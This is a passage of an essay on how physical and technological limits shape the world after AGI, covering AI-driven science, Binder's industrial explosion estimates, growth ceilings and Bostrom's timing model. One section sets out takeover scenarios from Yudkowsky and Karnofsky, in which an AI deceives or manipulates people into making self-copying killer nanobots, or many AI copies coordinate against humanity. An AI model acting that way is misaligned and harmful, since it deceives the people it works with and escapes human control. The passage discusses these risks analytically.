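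The record suggests that progress will come first where a computer can check the answer. AI has advanced fastest in these areas, such as proofs checked by Lean and Google's programs, which are checked by an automatic test. The A-Lab had trouble identifying its own products, and Anthropic's enzyme system needs more laboratory work before anyone knows whether it is useful. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years. Even without better models, laboratories could then have far more promising candidates than they can test.

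We also can't work out how often AI succeeds, because companies choose what to announce. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Drug trials are a partial exception, since companies usually have to register them in advance, which makes failures harder to hide.

None of these results is strong evidence for or against the ceiling argument, and few of the physical ones show AI going beyond human researchers. The best evidence that AI had done so would be a physical result that specialists had sought for years and that other laboratories could confirm. One example would be a superconductor that worked at ordinary pressure and at temperatures well above 151 kelvin, which physicists have sought for decades.

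## How fast could industry grow with technology already understood?

AI could transform industry without discovering better materials or building molecular machines. If it could control robots well enough to replace human workers, ordinary factories could make the robots, machines and power plants needed for more factories. How fast the factories multiplied would depend mainly on how much equipment and energy it takes to make more equipment.

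### What the production tables imply

Damon Binder estimates how fast industry could grow with technology already understood in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The latest detailed tables cover about 400 industries in 2017. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. His 1945 forecast of how much steel the United States would need in 1950 was off by a couple of percentage points, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026).

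The output of each industry has to supply the materials that other industries use up, replace worn-out equipment and provide new equipment. Binder looks for the mix of industries that can all grow at the same rate, g, if people consume nothing and the economy reinvests everything:

output = materials used up + replacements for worn-out equipment + g × equipment needed.

A simple example is an economy with a single industry. For every $1 of yearly output, it uses up 40 cents' worth of materials, replaces 10 cents' worth of equipment and needs a total stock of equipment worth 50 cents. That leaves 50 cents for new equipment, which is enough to produce another $1 a year, so the growth rate g is 1, or 100% a year. If each new machine starts work at once, the economy doubles in ln 2 / g years, or about eight months. Binder solves the same equation for all the industries together.

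Robots and computers replace labour in the calculation, and the economy has to make them like any other equipment, but they are a small part of the total. A $30,000 robot that worked day and night in place of people paid $30 an hour would do about $260,000 of work a year, so it would pay for itself in about six weeks. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, an economy whose factories ran day and night would double in 18 months instead of 10.5.

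| Fully automated economy | Maximum growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 2017, factories running day and night | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| The same, with construction delays and costlier mining and fuel | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Without offices and other facilities for human workers | 1.15 | 7.2 months |
| The same, with the shortest construction delays achieved so far | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
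| Without facilities for workers or delays, but with all energy from today's solar panels | 0.48 | 17 months |

Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Extra factories would also be of little use without extra people to staff them. Binder estimates that an automated economy would double every 20 months even if it reinvested only half its output.

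The rates of 1.15 and 0.48 differ because of energy. Binder calculates how long each industry's equipment must run to produce as much as the economy needs to replace that equipment. This takes about 18 days for steelworks, 29 days for makers of machine tools and 30 days for today's power stations, but 19 months for today's solar panels. An economy that ran on such panels could not grow faster than they could replace themselves.

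Leontief's success is only a partial test of these results, because the economy of 1950 was much like the one in his tables. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1.1% today. But an economy this different could also use better methods than those of 2017. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers known methods that don't suit present prices. Steel mills in 1947 used more workers and less machinery per tonne than mills do now, so the older method would be better once robots made labour cheap. Cheaper machines that wear out sooner would also make sense. If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine's last decades hardly matter. With these changes, Binder expects a maximum growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

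The present economy could not start growing at these rates immediately, because it makes too few machines and too little metal. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the transition industry by industry while keeping people's consumption at or above its present level. If new equipment takes half a year to come into use and the economy saves half its output, energy production in the model doubles after 4.3 years and again after another 2.3.

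### A solar grid that lasts one year

Today's panels for large solar farms take about a year to produce the energy it took to make them. This energy payback time is that long partly because manufacturers build the panels to survive 25 years outdoors. Binder asked how short it could become if every part of a solar grid had to last only one year.

Binder's panel is a plastic film that a machine unrolls across the ground and staples down. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, around a hundredth of the weight of an ordinary panel. Two layers of perovskite, each half a micrometre thick, absorb the light, and most of the rest of the film protects them. Making a square metre takes about 4.1 megajoules. He expects it to deliver about 40 watts in a sunny place, where the ground receives an average of 200 watts per square metre, so it would generate the energy used to make it in 28 hours.

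Most of the energy goes into delivering the power. For a grid that stores power overnight and sends it 1,000 kilometres, Binder's estimates are:

| Part of the grid | Megajoules per watt delivered | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters, power lines and towers | 0.57 | 6.6 days |
| Batteries | 0.17 | 2.0 days |
| Total | 0.90 | 10.4 days |

The panels take longer here to return the energy used to make them than they do alone, because some of their power is lost on the way. The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They return only about 55% of the energy they take in, but iron ore costs almost nothing. If industry could make every material at its Gibbs floor, the total would fall to 3.4 days, so more efficient processes could shorten it by at most a factor of about three.

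A payback time of 10.4 days would allow the grid to double in about a week if factories cost nothing. But someone also has to build the smelters and workshops, and fast growth leaves little time to recover the energy that went into them. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, must run for 16 days before the energy that has gone into its aluminium equals the energy it took to build the cell. If the grid grows at a rate g per day, its machines and factories are on average 1/g days old, and Binder's figures give

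1/g = 10.4 + 154g.

The first term on the right is the direct payback time in days, and the second adds the energy for the factories, which rises with the growth rate. The solution is g = 0.054, or a doubling time of 13 days. Including the time to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to about 16 days. Slow deliveries would lengthen it further, but Binder finds the grid could double within about a month even if every step in the supply chain added 12 days. If the factories were as heavy and expensive as today's, the grid could double in about 32 days before counting delays.

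Nobody has demonstrated such a grid. Cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency in laboratories, but no company makes them on a large scale, and they would have to last a year outdoors protected by a thin plastic film. One of the battery's catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. No engineering firm has designed the factories in detail, and Binder relied on Anthropic's Claude to estimate their size and construction time.

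Panels that failed after 100 days would hardly slow a grid that doubled every 16 days, because nearly 99% of its panels would be younger than that. Short lifetimes would matter more once growth stopped. A grid that took ten days to generate the energy needed to build it would then use about 3% of its output to replace itself if it lasted a year, and about 10% if it lasted 100 days. Simpler catalysts would matter even less, because Binder expects them to reduce the battery's efficiency only from 55% to about 50%.

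The figure of 16 days is a limit for energy production, and other industries may not keep up. In the model based on the 2017 tables, making energy free raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, a doubling time of five and a half months. Machine tools and steel then become the main constraint. To grow as fast as the grid, every other essential industry would also have to find lighter equipment and faster methods. Binder thinks mining and smelting probably could. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and computer chips, because their supply chains are much longer and he has no comparable design for them. Doubling in months therefore has much better support than doubling in weeks.

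### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, writing for Forethought in 2025, estimated a similar starting speed using simpler methods. They call the process an "industrial explosion" and divide it into three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It might watch through a phone's camera, tell each person what to do next and coordinate whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better instructions could double each worker's output, better management could triple a firm's, and people who had lost office jobs could double the number of manual workers. Together these would increase output twelvefold, which they round to tenfold. But ten times as much output would also need far more materials and machines, which better instructions can't supply.

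In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. American manufacturers produce value worth about half their physical capital each year, which suggests that the capital could copy itself in two years. Davidson and Hadshar think good AI management would shorten that to about one year. This agrees with Binder's result, but the two estimates are not fully independent because both use American data on the value of factories and their output.

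The third stage is nanotechnology, if it proves feasible. One estimate of its highest possible growth rate comes from animals, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Binder's energy calculation is a better guide for machines, and it also gives a doubling time of days to weeks. Algae double within hours, but they can't generate or transmit electricity.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate between these stages as robots become cheaper to make. From the history of other industries, they estimate that the number of robots will double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. By their rough calculation, the doubling time would drop below a day before the Earth ran out of room for more robots, but that seems to hold only near the fast end of their range. Suppose there are 10 million robots, their number doubles in a year, and each uses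 one kilowatt. Solar panels on all the world's land could power about 6 trillion robots, which is 19 doublings away. If the growth rate doubled after every two doublings in the number of robots, the doubling time would fall to about 17 hours. If it took three, the doubling time would fall to almost six days, and if it took five, to about six weeks.

### Reasons growth might be slower

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Grilo, 2026), the forum writer Vasco Grilo comments that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder's conclusion depends on AI automating everything. He says that economists who expect slow growth are implicitly predicting that it will not, and that they may be right.

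Even partial automation could allow production to grow a lot. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold (more than four doublings) before it ran short of people. But this assumes the freed workers could do the remaining task. If it took ten years to learn, the shortage would come much sooner.

The most specific objection, from a commenter on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, is that computer chip production may be too hard to double every year because it has long lead times and a very complex supply chain. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replies that chips are a small share of the equipment the economy needs, so the economy could make up for long delays by expanding chip factories early, though he says he has not investigated the question in detail. An industry's small share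 of spending doesn't show that it is easy to expand. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the tables combine such machines with many simpler products. Another commenter points out that older kinds of chips would be much easier to make in large numbers.

Robot production looks easier to expand than chip production, since robots use parts like those in cars. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged. In Binder's model, the economy has more than 20 million robots after about four years.

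Governments could also slow growth. Binder accepts that regulation will delay automation but doubts that governments could stop it, because any country that allowed it would soon be much richer and better armed than the rest. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rivals. However, this argument is weaker if advanced chips remain a bottleneck, because the few countries that make them could restrict everyone else's access.

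Several commenters wonder who would buy so much, and one asks who would want a new car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so ordinary demand could support at least three or four doublings. Further growth would need other reasons, such as an arms race, vast computing projects or construction in space. One reply suggests that people might want to remake the world to fit their ideology or religion. The commenter being replied to answers that such growth is technologically possible but isn't a normal extension of today's economy.

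In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond argues that demand could limit growth, since even a rich car collector has only 24 hours a day in which to drive. If owners spent all their income on more factories, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. Hammond expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but he struggles to imagine growth of 30% a year lasting, and at that rate the economy would still take 2.6 years to double. He also doubts that present institutions could survive such rapid change, and contrasts a car that reaches 60 miles an hour in four seconds with one that goes from 60 to 600 in the same time.

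His other main argument is that adding more of one input brings diminishing returns. His example is Qatar, where a nearly unlimited supply of migrant workers makes each extra worker worth little to employers. That applies less to Binder's economy, which adds workers, machines, mines and power plants together. Two identical steelworks, each with its own robots, should make twice as much steel as one if there is enough ore. This growth doesn't require better ideas, so Hammond's evidence that new ideas are getting harder to find doesn't count against the calculation either. His doubts about demand and institutions remain, because the production tables don't cover them.

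Diminishing returns from natural resources also slow growth, but only modestly at first. Binder expects copper mines to need two to three times as much equipment per tonne after several doublings, but the extra equipment needed to produce metals would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. Oil is scarcer, and building the equipment for an economy four times as large with present methods would use up most of the remaining oil.

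Vinding expects growth to keep slowing. The world economy grew by 5% to 6% a year in much of the 1960s and has grown by about 3% a year recently. He has also argued that expanding without efficiency gains would be expensive. By a direct estimate from the tables, an automated economy could still double in about a year without such gains. The slowdown so far occurred in an economy that could not manufacture its own workers, so it remains a good guide to future growth if AI leaves many essential jobs to people, but not if robots can do them all.

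### When growth would have to stop

Faster growth also means reaching the limits sooner. The world uses about 18 terawatts (trillion watts). At 40 watts per square metre, Binder's panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts if they covered all the Earth's land, or 333 times current use. The table shows how long it would take to reach that level and two higher limits.

| Limit | Doublings from 18 terawatts | Growing 2.3% a year | Doubling yearly | Doubling every 16 days |
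|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on all land | 8.4 | 250 years | 8 years | under 5 months |
| All sunlight that reaches the Earth | 13.2 | 400 years | 13 years | 7 months |
| The Sun's entire output | 44 | 1,300 years | 44 years | 2 years |

Real growth would take longer than these times, because it would slow down well before each limit. Covering all land with panels would leave no room for farms or forests, so a world with people in it would have to stop earlier. Materials would also run short. Binder calculates that his design would exhaust known reserves of caesium and iodine at around 100 terawatts, although seawater contains far more iodine and other cells might not need caesium. Panels on all land would take 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, more than three times the world's estimated resources, so engineers would have to use aluminium or something else for most of the wiring.

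In *Limits to economic growth* (Murphy, 2022), Murphy uses a growth rate of 2.3% a year because it multiplies energy use by ten each century, roughly as in the past. He also shows that heat would become a problem even if people found an unlimited source of energy. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose it only by radiating it into space. A warmer surface radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so Murphy estimates

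surface temperature = ((S + H) / 4σ)^(1/4) + 33 kelvin,

where S is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, H is the heat from human energy use, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates a surface's temperature to the heat it radiates. Both S and H are in watts per square metre of the Earth's cross-section, and the 33 kelvin roughly accounts for greenhouse gases. S is about 960 and H is now about 0.14. At 2.3% growth a year, the oceans would reach boiling point in just over 400 years. If energy use doubled every year, it would take about 14.

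Well before that, 6,000 terawatts from nuclear reactors would, by the same formula, warm the surface by about 3 degrees. Solar panels add less heat because they use light that would have reached the Earth anyway. But dark panels still absorb light that pale ground would have reflected, so only industry in space avoids this limit.

Murphy thinks energy use will probably peak within decades and then fall as fossil fuels run out, rather than grow for anything like 400 years. His heat calculation is much more certain than this forecast, which assumes solar power will replace little of the energy from those fuels.

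The economy could keep growing after energy use stopped rising if people kept finding more value in the same amount of energy. The energy used per dollar of world output has been falling by about 1% a year, but Murphy doubts that it could fall forever. Suppose physical goods make up half the economy when energy use stops growing, and the economy then grows tenfold each century. Physical goods would make up 5% of the economy after 100 years and 0.5% after 200, so food and energy would be almost free compared with people's incomes. Murphy finds that absurd for things that everyone needs and nobody can produce more of, since one rich person could buy them all and raise the price. He concludes that economic growth would end within about a century of energy use levelling off. This part of his case is weaker because it depends on how markets would behave. In rich countries, food has already fallen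 from most of household spending to a small part of it, although the supply of food could grow while that happened.

The economist Robin Hanson sets a looser limit by counting atoms. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms. An economy that grew tenfold each century would be 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 7,000 years, so each atom in the galaxy would have to support, on average, more than today's world economy. If the economy doubled every year, it would reach that size in about 230 years, in which time light would cross about 0.2% of the galaxy.

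## How do these limits change the outlook after AGI?

The first decades after AGI will depend on how much technology can still improve and how quickly AI can find and test the improvements. The limits may be near or far, and the search may be slow or fast, which gives four cases.

| | Slow search | Fast search |
|---|---|---|
| Limits near | Familiar technology, more cheaply run (Willems) | Quick gains for a few years, then a plateau (Cannell comes closest) |
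| Limits far | Known possibilities that take decades or longer to build (Kelly, titotal) | Molecular machines or fast spacecraft within years (Cotra's quoted forecast) |

### The first decades in each case

If technology is near its limits and the search for further advances is slow, the world after AGI would look much as Willems expects. People would still die of disease and stay close to the Earth, and future generations would find this century's technology much like their own. AGI could still change daily life by making existing knowledge cheap to use, which Genewein and colleagues call "Cognitive Industrialization". In 2045, for example, a patient might get an expert diagnosis in seconds for a disease that doctors still couldn't cure. Even if the best AI models stopped improving, falling costs would turn the work they can already do into a commodity, which would affect jobs, education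 and politics.

If the limits were near but AI searched quickly, it might use up the remaining improvements within a few years. Cannell comes closest to this view, because he thinks brains and cells already work near their physical limits. Once the improvements ran out, people could have more of everything but little that was new. Binder estimates that within about a decade of full automation, industry could give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American. That would require no discoveries, so it could also happen in Willems's world if AGI learned to run robots. However, Binder also thinks AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones after a few doublings, and that their inventions would transform production again.

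If the limits are distant and the search is slow, people would know that many technologies were possible long before they had them, as Kelly's argument about experiments implies. A 60-year-old might read a convincing plan for treating ageing and die before the trials ended. titotal's guess that molecular nanotechnology would take at least 60 years at the 2023 pace of research fits this case, as does Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for colonising galaxies, which allows millennia for inventing the machines.

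In Cotra's forecast, which Epoch AI quotes, technology is still far from its physical limits and the search for new technology is fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists some of the decisions people would face within a short time, such as what rights digital beings should have and who gets the resources in space. Institutions would not have time to debate these decisions for years or learn from their mistakes, as they normally do.

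Different technologies may belong to different cases, so molecular machines could arrive quickly while drugs for ageing still took a long time to test.

### Which dangers depend on new technology?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, describes one way it could do so. The AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then persuades someone to mix the products. The proteins assemble into a tiny factory, which builds "diamondoid bacteria", machines that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. These spread around the world, enter people's bodies and kill everyone at once. As *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* notes, Yudkowsky presents this as a "lower bound", meaning that a real superintelligence might find a better method.

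This scenario requires physical limits distant enough to allow machines much more capable than bacteria. The AI must also design these machines extremely quickly, with very few experiments, before anyone notices. Nanotechnology matters to the argument because the AI would no longer need human workers. An AI that killed everyone while it still relied on people to run power stations and chip factories would soon lose its own computers.

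Holden Karnofsky's argument in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on Cold Takes, needs neither assumption. He supposes that AI systems have roughly human abilities. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimates that whoever trained the first one could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. If the copies worked together against humanity, they could come to outnumber people and control more resources. At first they would need people for physical work, but they might pay or deceive people into doing it.

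In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman also assumes little new technology, only that computers and robots become as energy-efficient as human brains and bodies, which use about 20 and 100 watts respectively. Capturing 5% to 10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would provide about a million watts per person, enough to run the equivalent of 50,000 human brains or 10,000 human-sized robots for every person alive. This estimate would hold even if Cannell were right that no ordinary computer can be much more efficient than the brain.

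An engineered disease would not require advanced machines either, because evolution has already produced germs that copy themselves and kill people. But a pandemic would leave an AI without workers unless robots were already widespread.

If technology is close to its physical limits, there may be no invention, such as a perfect defence against nuclear missiles, that could let one country dictate terms to all the others. But a country could still gain an advantage by producing more. 80,000 Hours warns that countries which delay automation could face rivals with economies 10, 100 and then 1,000 times as large. If one of two equal economies doubled every year while the other stood still, those gaps would open after about 3, 7 and 10 years.

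Quantity can sometimes make up for less advanced technology. Suppose an enemy fires 1,000 warheads and each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping one. With ten interceptors for each warhead, about one warhead would get through on average. With 17, the chance that any got through would be under 1%. But this assumes that interceptors fail independently. A decoy that fooled one would probably fool the rest, and then only a better interceptor would help.

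Automation could also change the balance of power within countries without any new invention. Binder argues that governments have had to listen to their citizens partly because they needed taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers who live off oil revenue can already ignore their people, and he fears robots could let every government do the same.

Shulman thinks limits on what intelligence can achieve hardly affect his argument. He says weather is so chaotic that even an economy a trillion times larger might extend detailed forecasts by only a week or so, but a country could still copy its factories and machines. Cannell thinks the limits determine whether an AI could overpower humanity suddenly, by redesigning itself or building superior nanobots. They could both be right. If technology is already near its limits, Yudkowsky's nanobots are ruled out, but a takeover through numbers is not. That would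 probably take longer, and people could see the robots and data centres being built, so they would have more time to respond.

### What would superintelligence be worth to people now alive?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people now alive should want superintelligence, given that it might kill them all. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, because without it everyone will die of something else. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeded, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and they would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching at once then raises life expectancy if

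(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. If ageing remained untreated and people gained only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Lifespan also affects how long it is worth waiting. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% today and falls by a tenth of its value each year as researchers make AI safer. One person in 40 dies each year before the launch. In Bostrom's model,

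expected years = years lived while waiting + (chance of surviving the wait × chance that the launch succeeds × years left after success).

| Launch | If success brings 1,400 years | If success brings 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1,120 | 48 |
| In ten years | 1,023 | 52 |
| Never | 40 | 40 |

With radical life extension, a ten-year delay shortens the average person's expected life by almost 100 years, while without it the same delay adds about four years. The best delay is eight months with life extension, when the risk is still nearly 19%, and almost 11 years without it, by which time the risk has fallen to about 6%. Delay does more harm with life extension because a successful launch would then prevent nearly all the deaths that occur during the wait, rather than only a third of them.

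A slow search for treatments would reduce the benefit of a successful launch, but it might not change whether launching now is better than waiting. If treatments took 30 years to arrive after a successful launch, just under half of the people in the model would live to receive them. Average life expectancy after success would be about 680 years instead of 1,400, and launching now would still give more expected years of life than waiting ten years (546 versus 503). But the model gives everyone the same yearly risk of death. In reality, few people over 80 would survive the 30 years, so the speed of the search would largely determine who benefits.

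The highest acceptable risk also depends on how good life is after the launch. If life became twice as good, the limit in the 60-year case would rise from 33% to 67%. If life became twice as good but no longer than now, the limit would still be 50%. Some of that improvement could come from cheap goods and robot labour, which don't depend on discoveries about ageing. But nobody has measured how much better life would be.

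People who care less about the distant future would give less weight to a very long life. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, 1,400 expected years count as only about 33. The highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%, and the best delay in the example rises from eight months to 2.6 years.

A treatment for ageing that arrived before superintelligence would weaken the case for haste. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. They might then prefer to wait 50 years for safer AI, because the wait would carry no more risk of death than about ten years does now. So even if the limits on lifespan are far beyond current lifespans, that favours an early launch only if people need superintelligence to reach them.

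Bostrom concludes that even modest life extension can justify fairly high risks. He suggests moving quickly towards AGI, then being ready to pause briefly before using it widely. Someone who shares Willems's expectations would doubt even the extra 20 years of life. If AGI improved neither the length nor the quality of life, Bostrom's model would justify no risk. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom rejects Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

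The model also counts only people who are already alive. Bostrom says in a note introducing the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that any overall judgement would have to include other important factors. The omission matters because people who think mainly of their own survival may accept more danger than is good for humanity. Binder raised this concern in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021). He was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish decision-makers should be willing to accept a higher risk. The hope of living for 1,400 years would tempt them further.

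### How much is at stake beyond the solar system?

If settlement stopped at the edge of the solar system, humanity would lose access to nearly all the resources in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system offers about 2 billion times as much energy as the Earth. The figures in the last two rows of the table are probably too high because they are calculated as if every star were like the Sun and every galaxy had 100 billion stars.

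| Where settlement stops | Energy compared with the Earth's |
|---|---|
| Earth | 1 |
| Solar system | 2 × 10⁹ |
| Our galaxy | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| The 4.1 billion galaxies within reach of the fastest probes | 8 × 10²⁹ |

How much this matters depends on how someone values additional resources. If twice the resources would support twice as many good lives, and that would be twice as good, then stopping at the solar system loses all but a tiny fraction of the possible value. On this view, the feasibility of travel between the stars largely determines how much is at stake in the long-term future. If each tenfold increase in resources instead adds the same amount of value, stopping at the solar system loses roughly two-thirds, because going from the Earth to the solar system provides about nine of the 30 possible tenfold increases. People who care mainly about those now alive and the next few generations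 would lose almost nothing, because no settlement could bring those generations much from other galaxies in their lifetimes.

Even without distant resources, an enormous number of lives would be at stake. The Earth could remain habitable for about another billion years. If 8 billion people lived on it throughout that time, for 80 years each, about 10¹⁷ people would live in the future, a million times as many as have been born so far.

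Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays in technology could be worthwhile for the sake of future generations if they made extinction less likely. The argument doesn't depend on settling other stars. Ten years are a hundred-millionth of a billion-year future, so a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one in 100 million. That assumes civilisation would otherwise last. If a civilisation confined to one planet had a one in 10,000 chance of extinction each year, its expected future would be only 10,000 years, and a ten-year delay would have to lower the risk by at least a tenth of a percentage point. Settling other stars would make extinction less likely, because one disaster would be unlikely to kill everyone.

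Even if travel between the stars were impossible, the decision about who gets the solar system's resources would remain urgent, because whoever controlled the first industry in space could claim far more than the Earth holds. The decision would lose most of its importance only if industry could not leave the Earth.

### Would a low ceiling make the future more stable?

In a 2013 paper, Bostrom defined technological maturity as a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. He counted a permanent failure to reach it as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. By this definition, humanity on Willems's plateau would be close to maturity if physics allowed little beyond today's technology, but would have suffered a catastrophe if much more were possible and people never found it. People living on the plateau might not know which had happened, because research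 would stop producing large improvements in either case.

A low ceiling on technology would remove some sources of instability. Nobody could upset the balance of power with a radically new weapon, and laws would have time to catch up with technology. Vinding suggests that small changes may matter most while growth is fastest, because growth would magnify their effects, though he calls this far from clear. If he is right, decisions made during rapid growth could shape everything that followed, and the future would be harder to change once growth stopped.

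But nuclear weapons already exist, and a low ceiling on technology would not remove them. If existing technology gave civilisation a one in 500 chance of collapse each year, civilisation would have about a one in seven chance of lasting 1,000 years. More advanced technology might provide better defences, although it might also create worse weapons. An end to growth could also cause conflict, because one country could then become richer only if another became poorer.

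If technological limits kept people within the solar system, it would also be easier for one government to rule everyone. Light takes about four hours to reach Neptune but about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so no central government could respond to events around distant stars. A single government might prevent war, but a tyranny with no rivals and no new technology to threaten it could last a very long time.

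Binder thinks physical limits will matter less than political choices, because the same machines can build either drones or hospitals.
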